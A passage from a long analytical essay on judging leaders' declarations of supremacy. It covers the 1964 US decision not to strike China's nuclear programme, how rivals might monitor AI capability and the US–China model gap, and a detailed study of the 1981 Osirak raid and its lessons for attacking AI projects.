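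Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did the most to change the argument. In 1963 he judged it "exceedingly unlikely" that a nuclear-armed China would use its weapons first unless it was under serious attack, because American forces could devastate China and China could not reach the United States. *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (The Diplomat, 2017) quotes his advice that "present policies require no change". In a second study, in April 1964, he considered an attack by American aircraft, Taiwanese aircraft, agents inside China or a parachuted sabotage team. He accepted that a successful attack would remove India's immediate reason to build its own bomb. But the United States might not know all the targets, and even a successful attack would delay China by perhaps four or five years. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and much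 of the world would regard the attack as unprovoked.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let the test happen rather than attack without provocation. They left open the options of striking if war broke out and of acting with Moscow. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador rebuffed Bundy. Johnson was running for election as the candidate of peace, which gave him another reason to wait.

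China tested its bomb on 16 October, and the debris showed that Washington had misunderstood the programme. The CIA had expected a plutonium bomb and believed that the reactor making the plutonium was at Baotou. The bomb instead used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson had thought might never be finished. The most practicable of his options, sending a sabotage team to destroy Baotou, would have left Lanzhou running.

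On the day of the test, Beijing promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The promise was easy to make, but China then kept a small arsenal for decades and did not use the bomb as cover for attacking its neighbours. Burr and Richelson conclude that the CIA and State Department judgement that Mao would be cautious was a better guide to his conduct than his "cavalier rhetoric". They also think that an American attack on China's nuclear programme would have done far more harm than good.

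Mao's talk of nuclear war came to nothing, but the economic ambitions in the same speech proved disastrous. He predicted that China might overtake Britain in fifteen years, with its steel output rising from about 5 million tons in 1957 to 40 million. The next year he launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign of forced industrialisation that led to a famine in which tens of millions of Chinese people died. He had the power to order steel production, and local officials had strong reasons to obey. Advisers should pay more attention to the aims a leader can immediately order carried out than to those that sound most threatening abroad.

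American talk was no easier to interpret. Foster remembered Kennedy thinking aloud about "an anonymous airplane" that might destroy the Chinese plants, but Bundy later dismissed the White House discussions as talk without real intent. Historians with access to many of the documents still disagree about whether Kennedy meant to strike.

### Whether restraint was safe

These cases suggest that leaders may talk alarmingly about war without planning one, so alarming words alone are a poor guide to what leaders will do. But two good outcomes are weak evidence that restraint is safe. If restraint led to catastrophe three times in ten, two cases in a row would still end well about half the time. Both of these cases also came close to ending badly. The Cuban missile crisis could have become a nuclear war, and in 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border while Moscow threatened China's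 nuclear sites.

Khrushchev's boast also came true after he lost power. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* recounts that American analysts overestimated the Soviet force in 1960, then tended to underestimate it for the rest of the decade because they did not see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match American missiles. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to an intelligence document reposted by The Black Vault, compared with 1,054 in the United States. An adviser who dismissed the boasts in 1961 would have been right at the time but would have had to reconsider within the decade.

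Some fears about a Chinese bomb were justified in Asia. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan followed with its own programme, with Chinese help. George Rathjens, an American arms control official, had complained in December 1964 that Robert Johnson gave too little weight to this danger. He also disputed Johnson's confidence in American superiority, arguing that losing two or three leading cities would hurt the United States far more than China.

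Burr and Richelson do not claim that restraint is always the best choice. Johnson's case for waiting depended on the United States still being able to deter China after it had the bomb. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about superintelligence, a government that waited and turned out to be wrong could not fall back on deterrence.

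## Checking a declaration against AI capability

Satellite photographs settled the argument over Khrushchev's missiles because a launch site is large and outdoors. Satellites can photograph data centres too, but a data centre looks much the same whether its owner is training a superintelligence or running a chatbot. An adviser checking a declaration of AI supremacy also needs to know what the data centre is used for, and whether that could give the speaker the dominance he promises.

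### Signs that a programme is real

The most visible sign of AI capability is a computing cluster, thousands of chips wired together to work on one task. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 70 megawatts, or roughly twice that with their servers and cooling, and a rival can see the substations and cooling plant they need. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) estimate in *Superintelligence Strategy* that building underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Even a buried cluster would be ambiguous evidence of a bid for supremacy, because a government might harden its clusters only to be safe from attack, as Mazarr recommends.

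Cluster size also becomes a less reliable guide to AI capability each year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites estimates that each year the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold and the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3.5 to 10. At those rates, matching a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take between 1,000 and about 8,000 of the same chips in two years. A red line set at a fixed cluster size would therefore soon miss dangerous projects.

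An intelligence service also cannot just wait for one enormous training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on the final runs that produced its models, and the rest on experiments. Chinese companies have similar ratios.

A serious programme also needs a steady supply of chips. The United States blocks sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), three American security agencies said in September that Chinese developers were extracting capabilities from American models, a practice called distillation. A laboratory that learns from a rival's models can stay close behind but will struggle to overtake the rival that way, so distillation is weak evidence of a bid for a permanent lead.

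Researchers are harder to count than chips. Total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, but that includes sales staff. Changes in where researchers work and whether they publish may be more informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. If the best researchers from several companies stopped publishing and moved to one site, the adviser should take notice, although laboratories already keep much of their work secret for commercial reasons.

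Military contracts show that a government wants to use AI in war, as most large governments do. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, mention Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, far less than a frontier data centre costs. Foreign officials may link a company to its government even without a contract. The paper cites research on Chinese military writers who treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power.

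### How far China and open models trail

The research organisation Epoch AI found that American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, as measured by its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a study by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anyone can download and run open models, also called open-weight models, and many of the best are Chinese. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, compares results on 17 tests. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the most recent figure.

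| Source | What trails the American or closed frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| NDTV | Leading Chinese open models in 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on private tests | 8 to 10 months |
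| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Ahmed | Chinese models, November 2026 | Possibly up to 9 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the models tend to do better on those than on questions they weren't trained on. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to the American models of the day. CAISI used private tests and placed it nearer to GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier.

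The two governments also have opposite reasons to slant the figures. CAISI said that the gap was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points to an independent index on which the gap has held fairly steady. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. A gap in scores does not convert neatly into a lead in months, because the last few points on a test may be the hardest to gain. Rankings also change fast. The Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, after American companies released newer models.

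On nearly all these figures, China is less than a year behind the United States. A state can do a great deal with a lead of several months, but China has stayed close behind for more than three years, which suggests that a rival can still catch up. The intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja fear could make that impossible.

### AI that does AI research

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. They write that even a tenfold speedup overall would fit a decade of progress into a year.

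Laboratories already report large gains from using their own models. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview reported a roughly fourfold improvement in staff productivity. The company also said that each engineer was adding about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, put their own gain at between 1.4 and 2 times. These are all self-reports, and more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. In laboratories' own tests, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they often failed at complex debugging.

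Cunningham and colleagues ask whether gains like these could produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. If A is the efficiency of the algorithms, C is the capability of the models and D is the rate at which researchers improve A, progress accelerates when

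(elasticity of D to A) + (elasticity of D to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1.

The first term is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. It is usually well below one, because people find the easy ideas first. The product is AI's contribution. If the total is below one, growth slows unless people keep adding researchers and chips.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with Epoch's index. Raising a model's score by one unit takes roughly 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency, so each unit gained must make research at least about 15 per cent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. From the gains engineers report, they estimate that each unit has made research only about 9 per cent more productive since coding agents appeared. If that estimate is right, self-sustaining acceleration has not begun.

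The authors call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and add that the return has been rising and that an acceleration in the near future remains possible. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also describes weaker loops of improvement as arguably already at work, but leaves open whether stronger ones would stall or demand ever more resources. For example, factories cannot speed up the manufacture of better chips without limit. It would help an adviser to know what share of a laboratory's computing goes to running AI researchers, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it.

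### What outsiders cannot see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold describes four obstacles to monitoring a rival's AI programme. Chips, computing power and data centres are poor measures of progress, because a new algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. Progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to report. The work is spread over many sites, with at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States alone. Finally, spying can itself cause a crisis, because an agent checking how close a laboratory has come to superintelligence looks just like one stealing its secrets.

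Arnold's main example of the first obstacle is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 by performing well at a low reported cost. The example is a little weaker than it looks, because the best-known figure, under $6 million, covered only the final training of R1's base model and left out the earlier experiments. DeepSeek needed more hardware than the headlines implied, so counting chips would have been some help, although Washington could not have learned from the count how good the model was.

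In Arnold's example of a false positive, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud service. That mistake could lead to sabotage and then retaliation. In his example of a false negative, the analysts miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until China has superintelligence. Arnold thinks that fear of a false negative could push each side to attack first, especially if it expected the other to reason the same way.

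Better spying would reduce these errors, but civilian and military AI would still be hard to tell apart, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). The same technology often serves both purposes. Software that routes parcels can route ammunition, and a network of drones that monitors crops could, with small changes, look for troops. Converting such a system might take only hours. Inspection is also harder than it is for nuclear technology, which occupies its own buildings, so inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about the host's army. To establish what an AI model is for, AI inspectors might have to examine its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it, which would expose commercial and military secrets well beyond the matter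 in dispute. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of overlapping uses and intrusive inspection the "dead zone" for arms control.

Governments can make military and civilian uses of AI easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed space rockets and long-range missiles in similar ways. By the 1970s they had put their missiles in hardened underground silos and kept their space rockets above ground, which made the two easy to distinguish. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies could agree to run military AI on separate hardware or mark it in ways that others can check. A government that talked of dominance but wanted only commercial success would have good reason to accept such rules.

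Sarah Kreps argues in another chapter that, until something like that exists, the years before AGI arrives may be the most dangerous. Governments then know that something powerful may be coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are or what would provoke them. A government that cannot distinguish defence from preparation for attack tends to assume the worst, and may decide that striking early is safer than falling behind. Kreps compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that a faster race would be safer if it were open enough for rivals to follow each other's progress.

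Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks that speed itself is the danger because it makes companies cut corners on safety. Kreps's remedy also takes for granted the openness it requires, and she admits that a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own could lose out. Her account of the danger is more convincing than her remedy, and it helps explain why officials who cannot see into laboratories pay so much attention to declarations.

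### Whether the capability could deliver dominance

Even a real and advanced AI programme might not achieve what a leader has promised. Fearon argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that AGI would not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. A country that became far richer or better armed through AI would still face the threat of nuclear retaliation.

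To escape nuclear retaliation, the country would need either to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or to stop every one that the enemy launched. The first would mean finding and simultaneously hitting submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If the enemy had 100 hidden weapons and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others, at least one would survive about 63 per cent of the time. Decoys could reduce the attacker's chance of success further. Fearon adds that an enemy facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

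Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue others with cyberweapons or drones while nuclear deterrence still held, from a "strategic monopoly", in which deterrence failed. They suggest that sensors might expose submarines by making the oceans transparent, that AI might locate every mobile launcher, and that missile defences might stop any missiles that survived. They add that the decisive weapon might be one that nobody has yet imagined.

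They offer these weapons as possibilities and do not show that any would work. Fearon can suggest a countermeasure to each, but countermeasures take time, and a state cannot rebuild its submarine fleet in a month. If AI research accelerated enough, an attacker might gain an advantage before its rivals could adapt. But the attacker would also need time to turn a design into factories, weapons and trained units. Fearon also accepts that AI could help a state defeat a country without nuclear weapons, or seize territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital.

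Fearon's argument may do more to restrain the leader than to reassure the rivals. A president who is only fairly sure of destroying an enemy's arsenal has a strong reason not to try, but the enemy cannot be certain that he will hold back. Patell and Guest, who also doubt that AI would give anyone a decisive advantage, warn that a government may take preventive action because it believes otherwise. Fearon's argument gives the adviser a reason to wait for better evidence if her country has well-protected nuclear forces, but it offers her much less reassurance if her country has none.

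### Putting words and capability together

| | Strong AI capability | Weak AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Declares supremacy as an aim** | United States: announces a race for "global dominance" and has built every frontier model since 2023 | United Arab Emirates: aims to be a world leader by 2031 but depends on imported American chips |
| **Does not** | China: officials condemn dominance, while its best models trail by months | Switzerland: its public universities released an open model, Apertus, in 2025 and claim no supremacy |

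China does not fit its cell perfectly, because its 2017 plan set a target for leadership. Still, a policy of threatening any country that talks of dominance would target the Emirates but not China, which has a much better chance of achieving it. The American cell is the one where declared ambition and capability match, but the match does not prove a bid for supremacy, because the capability also has commercial uses. An adviser should be careful about calling a capability weak or strong when she cannot see it. The same problem arises in the case of Iraq's missing weapons.

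The invented example can also take account of capability. After the rival's speech, the adviser put the chance of a real bid at 13 per cent. She now learns that the government has moved its best laboratory's main cluster from paying customers to a closed research programme. Suppose observers would see this act in 70 per cent of real bids and 10 per cent of other programmes. Out of 1,000 governments in the rival's position, 80 would be making a bid and have declared it, and 540 would have declared without making one. Observers would see the act in 56 of the first group and 54 of the second, so the chance of a real bid rises to 56 in 110, or about 51 per cent. Whether that justifies a threat depends on the harm each kind of error would do, which a later section covers.

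Most of the increase comes from the act. If the adviser had ignored the speech, the same discovery would have raised her estimate from 10 per cent to about 44 per cent.

The calculation assumes that, within each group, making the speech does not change a government's chance of taking over the cluster. That may be wrong for governments without a bid, because officials might requisition the computers to show that they are following the president's slogan. If 30 per cent of the governments that made the speech without making a bid did this, the final figure would be 26 per cent.

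Commercial data centres weaken the result further. If the adviser had learned only that the rival was building an enormous data centre, she would have to allow for all the governments and companies that build them for profit.

| Share of programmes without a bid that show the same sign | Chance of a real bid after the speech and the sign |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 70% | 13% |

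In the last row the sign is as common without a bid as with one, and the adviser has learned nothing from it.

She may also look for the act and fail to find it. If her intelligence service would certainly have noticed the act, her estimate should fall from 13 per cent to about 5. If the service would have missed it half the time, her estimate should fall only to about 9.

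## The 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s dropped sixteen bombs on an unfinished nuclear reactor outside Baghdad. The attack lasted about a minute and a half and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel said that Iraq had intended to use the reactor to make atomic bombs, and it cited statements by the Iraqi leader, Saddam Hussein, about their intended target. Britain had read Hitler's aims and waited, and the United States had decided against bombing China's nuclear plants. Because Israel did attack, its raid offers some evidence of what a preventive attack on an unfinished project can achieve.

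### What the reactor could produce

Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, according to the political scientist Dan Reiter in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to supply a research reactor, known as Osirak, and a smaller one for training.

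A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238, the common form of uranium, absorbs spare neutrons from the core. Osirak's core was to sit in a pool of ordinary water, which absorbs many of those neutrons. To make a useful amount of plutonium, Iraq would have had to put extra uranium in the core or surround the core with it, then separate the plutonium in laboratory equipment bought from Italy.

The estimates Reiter collected differ by a factor of 25. The most advanced bomb designs need about 5 kilograms of plutonium, and an Iraqi design would probably have needed more.

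| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| French | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israeli | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid, 2004 | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

The CIA thought that a blanket could raise plutonium output to 10 kilograms a year, but that Iraq would struggle to build one without the French or the inspectors noticing. Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbade it to make nuclear weapons and opened its reactors to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's inspectors were to come every two to four weeks. French technicians, who were to stay until 1989, filed daily reports. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the pool. It would also have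 used extra fuel, which Iraq had to get from France.

Critics of the safeguards pointed out that Iraq had shut inspectors out for some months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid, and that a wartime blackout could blind the cameras. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. His argument depends heavily on France being willing to cut off a paying customer. France had wanted to supply a low-enriched fuel that was useless for bombs, but it was not yet commercially available and Iraq refused it. In 1980 France delivered about 12 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 per cent, which is weapons grade. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) reports that declassified American documents strongly suggest the European builders had contained Iraq's ambitions. Israel could not be sure they would continue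 to do so.

Israeli officials disagreed about how much time they had. Yehoshua Saguy, the head of military intelligence, thought Iraq needed five to ten years to produce the material for a bomb. Menachem Begin, the prime minister, relied on a worst case of one or two years. Bombing a running reactor could also spread radioactive material, which gave Begin a reason to strike before Iraq loaded the fuel. He said the radiation would have endangered Baghdad, though an analyst at the Congressional Research Service thought lethal doses there were very unlikely.

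After the raid, Begin said it had also destroyed a secret installation 40 yards underground, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Begin says raid destroyed secret installation, too*. He may have been referring to the hall beneath the reactor that Reiter describes. The hall was for work with neutrons, and Iraq could have made plutonium there, though less efficiently than in the core.

### What Iraq had said

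Iraq's official position was that the reactor was for research and eventually for electricity. Israel countered with a remark from the autumn of 1980. Iran had bombed the site on 30 September, eight days after Iraq invaded Iran. At a press conference two days after the Israeli raid, Begin read out what he said was an Iraqi statement in a Baghdad newspaper. The version printed in Time's *Attack* told Iranians not to fear the reactor, which was intended for use "against the Zionist enemy" and not against them.

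The Israeli government's announcement, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Menachem Begin Administration*, attributes the remark to Saddam himself. According to the announcement, he said that the Iranians had attacked in vain because Iraq was building the reactor "against Israel alone". A statement by Saddam would carry different authority from one by a newspaper, but both versions reached the world through the Israeli government. Only the Iraqi text could show who made the remark, so the remark is best described as Israel's account of an Iraqi statement.

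A press report from the same week (6 October 1980), preserved in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, quotes an Iraqi minister as "quite certain" that Israeli fighters had taken part in the September raid. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2012) shows that the CIA had already attributed the raid to Iran. Baghdad could have both blamed Israel and reassured the Iranians, but both messages suited a government that wanted to turn a war with Iran into a quarrel with Israel.

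Even if the remark is genuine, it is weak evidence of the reactor's purpose. Iraq wanted to discourage further Iranian raids, and telling Iranians that the reactor threatened somebody else might have helped whether or not Iraq meant to build a bomb. The remark also gave Israel a reason to attack, and that risk makes it slightly better evidence than an ordinary boast.

An older statement is more direct. Reiter quotes Saddam as saying in September 1975 that buying the French reactors was the first real step towards "an Arab atomic weapon", whatever their declared purpose. This quotation is also second-hand, as Reiter takes it from a book by the Israeli journalist Shlomo Nakdimon.

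The best evidence of Saddam's intentions is in Iraqi records that American forces captured after 2003. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011) describes a June 1978 speech in which he told military officials that Israel could halt any Arab advance by threatening to use nuclear weapons. If Iraq had them too, he said, the threats would cancel out and larger Arab armies could fight a long conventional war. In March 1979 he told senior officials that Iraq should press the Soviet Union for a bomb, adding, "we only want one weapon". According to the paper, Saddam's statements in these records make a stronger case for an Israeli attack than Israeli officials could have made at the time.

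Begin was therefore right about Saddam's hostility and probably right that he wanted a bomb. But Saddam's plan in 1979 was to get the weapon from Moscow, and that plan is not evidence that Osirak could have produced one. In its announcement, Israel cited sources "whose reliability is beyond any doubt", and it may have had informants who reported similar remarks. Israel did not publish that evidence, so other governments had to judge the raid mainly by the public statements and the reactor.

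The newspaper remark cannot have started Israel's campaign against Osirak. In April 1979 explosions damaged the reactor's core in a French warehouse, and assassins later killed three scientists connected with the project. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, by former State Department official Bennett Ramberg, treats both as Israeli operations. Ramberg writes that when Begin convened his security cabinet on 14 October 1980, Saguy and the deputy prime minister, Yigael Yadin, were among those who doubted that Iraq could build a bomb or that a strike would work, and they warned of political damage. In his account, the ministers did not argue about whether Saddam was hostile.

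### The Begin doctrine

The government's announcement of 8 June contained a general policy: "On no account shall we permit an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction". A week later Begin told an American television audience that the attack would be "a precedent for every future government in Israel". Commentators named the policy after him.

The Begin Doctrine requires both enmity and capability. Israel did not threaten France over its nuclear weapons, and it did not bomb every hostile state. Iraq's enmity was easy to establish, since it had fought Israel in 1948, had never signed an armistice, and had sent troops to the Syrian front in 1973. The capability test was much looser, because the doctrine's word "develop" covers a reactor that had never run.

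Some of the raid's defenders came close to dropping that test. *A legal defense of the Israeli raid*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in June 1981, argued that Israel did not have to prove Iraq was making bombs. It was enough that the reactor might help Iraq in its "announced program" against Israel, just as a belligerent may bomb an ordinary power station. A later section covers the law, but the practical difficulty is that an enemy's power stations, steelworks and universities could all help it in a war.

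The doctrine does not require an enemy to declare its ambitions. Iraq's statements linked the doctrine's two conditions by indicating that the weapons would be aimed at Israel. Israel also applied the doctrine in 2007, when it bombed a Syrian reactor that the government there had never announced and later denied was a reactor.

### Resolution 487

On 19 June 1981 the United Nations Security Council voted 15 to 0 for Resolution 487. The Council strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and told Israel not to repeat it. It also recognised Iraq's right to develop nuclear technology and its entitlement to redress, and called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to the IAEA. The agency had found no breach of Iraq's safeguards agreement. Niger's delegate told the Council that the raid was a premeditated military act and dismissed Israel's "avowed fear" of an Iraqi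 bomb.

The United States voted for the resolution. Its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, called the raid shocking and compared it to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, reportedly said that Begin "must have lost control of his senses", according to British files described in The Jewish Chronicle's *Israel's raid on Osirak*. But the penalties were light. Washington held back four F-16s for about two months and blocked punitive action at the UN. Ronald Reagan evidently accepted that there was a threat, since he wrote in his diary that Begin should have told the Americans and the French, who could have done something to "remove the threat".

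American opinion later moved towards Begin. Dick Cheney, defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making "our job easier". A state considering a similar attack could conclude that allies will condemn and then forgive it, but Israel had a superpower to shield it from sanctions.

### What happened to Iraq's programme

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer draws on new Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists, and argues that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Until then, Iraq's pursuit of a nuclear weapon had been "both directionless and disorganized", in a phrase Ramberg quotes, and Saddam had put two of his leading scientists in prison. Jeffrey Fields, writing for USC Dornsife, calls Iraq's desire for the bomb at that stage "more aspirational than operational".

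After the raid, Saddam released one of the two, the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, and returned him to the programme in September 1981. That month Iraq set up a secret weapons programme with its own staff and ample funds, according to an article by Braut-Hegghammer quoted in the New Statesman. Jafar recalled Saddam telling him that Iraq could not hold off Israel in future "without something to deter them with". Another Iraqi scientist, Imad Khadduri, says in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility *Began* Weapons Program* that the bombing made him and his colleagues angry enough to work on a military project. Scientists who later worked on a bomb have a motive to blame Israel, but Saddam's decision to free Jafar is consistent with their account.

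Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. His sources are Jafar and the defector Khidhir Hamza, whose former co-author concluded that Hamza had begun to exaggerate his experiences. The History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* gives Hamza's figure as 12,000 scientists and technicians within six years. +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi* quotes the journalist Bob Woodward's figure of 5,000 people. The programme clearly became much larger, but these numbers are too inconsistent to show by how much.

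Iraq's nuclear program also became much harder to detect. Jafar persuaded Saddam to remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and learn to deceive the inspectors, who could then confirm that Osirak lay in ruins while Iraq worked elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their plants. Iraq gave up on plutonium from Osirak and tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges and electromagnets. It had one working centrifuge by August 1990 and planned to build 1,000. Jafar expected enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. Outsiders learned the details only after the Gulf War, as Chatham House's *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme* (2024) points out.

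### Whether the delay mattered

The raid's defenders reply that Iraq had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. Kenneth Pollack, who served on the US National Security Council, argued that the raid delayed Saddam just long enough to prevent him from ever getting one. Tamsett argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult. Braut-Hegghammer partly agrees, finding that the new route was slower and more demanding.

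Reiter argues that Iraq would probably have had no bomb in 1991 even without the raid. Inspectors would have caught it making plutonium at Osirak, and France would have stopped supplying fuel. Iraq also had not yet learned to make the explosive lenses that compress a bomb's core or the device that starts the chain reaction, so plutonium alone would not have been enough. If he is right, Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991 does not show that the raid worked.

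Reiter's argument is weakest on what Saddam would have done without the raid. Saddam might have failed to get plutonium from Osirak and then started a secret programme in 1985 instead of 1981. An attack that brought the programme forward would still have deprived Iraq of its French reactor. Reiter accepts that Iraq might have started a secret programme eventually, but he thinks the raid made it do so sooner, a claim nobody can test.

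Pollack's argument also depends on luck. Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990, three or four years before Jafar expected to have the material for a bomb. American bombing in 1991 missed large parts of the enrichment programme, and inspectors had to find and destroy the rest. If Saddam had waited until 1995, people might now remember the Israeli raid as the reason Iraq got nuclear weapons.

The raid destroyed a reactor that could make plutonium only slowly, but Iraq kept the French uranium fuel, which was already weapons grade. After invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash effort to turn this fuel into a weapon but did not finish.

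In an American record of 8 June 1981 released by the National Security Archive (1981), Saguy estimated that Iraq would need three to four years to rebuild Osirak, giving "the free world time to wake up". France did decline to rebuild it after talks collapsed in 1984, but otherwise the world relaxed because it thought the danger was over. Braut-Hegghammer has asked of such delays, "time to do what?" An attacker who gains a few years still has to strike again, contain the programme or remove the government.

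On this evidence, the raid probably made Saddam more determined to get a bomb, but its effect on when he might have got one remains uncertain. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* says Scott Silverstone, a professor at West Point, calls such an outcome the "preventive war paradox", in which an operation can succeed militarily but leave the attacker less secure in the long run.

### Osirak and AI programmes

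Ramberg describes Osirak as a "solitary, soft target". An adviser who wants to cite the raid as a precedent for attacking an AI project needs to check how many of the same conditions apply to that project.

| Condition | Osirak in 1981 | A leading AI programme in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Relations | Iraq had fought Israel and never made peace | The United States and China trade, negotiate and are not at war |
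| Target | One reactor, above ground | Many data centres and laboratories |
| Replacement | Needed French consent | The owner can shift work to other clusters |
| Retaliation | Iraq was busy fighting Iran and had no nuclear weapons | Both countries have nuclear weapons |
| Outside supervision | French technicians and IAEA inspectors | Nothing comparable |

The lack of supervision may seem to strengthen the case for attacking an AI programme, but without inspectors an attacker would also know much less about its target. Reiter thinks that the raid on Osirak was unnecessary partly because France could have cut off the reactor's fuel. No foreign supplier has that much control over an AI laboratory. The United States can refuse to sell China more chips, but the chips it has already sold will keep working for years. As for knowledge of the target, Israel knew that Osirak was a nuclear reactor,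 yet its estimate of how much plutonium the reactor could make was very different from the CIA's.

Begin's deadline for the strike was the loading of the reactor's fuel. The equivalent deadline for an AI project might be the end of a training run, because the owner can then copy the finished model to other sites. A saboteur would have to act before then, when nobody could yet test what the finished model could do, and so would tend to give too much weight to the project's declared purpose. Destroying the computing cluster would also leave the researchers and their knowledge in place, as the raid did in Iraq.

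In 1981 Saddam sincerely wanted nuclear weapons, but the Osirak reactor was unsuitable for making them and his programme was disorganised. The attack led him to give the programme the organisation and money it lacked. Sabotage might have the same effect on a government that has boasted of AI dominance but done little to achieve it.

The Osirak precedent would fit best if a country had put its whole AI effort into one cluster of imported chips and was already at war with the state considering the attack. Such a country would be fairly easy to stop, but also among the least likely to dominate AI.

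## The 2003 invasion of Iraq

In March 2003 the United States and Britain led an invasion of Iraq, mainly to remove weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Iraq turned out to have no significant stocks of them. Iraq had formally denied having banned weapons, though people sometimes remember the war as a result of Saddam Hussein's boasting. It published a long declaration for the United Nations on 7 December 2002, and the confident claims that it was lying came mainly from the US and British governments.

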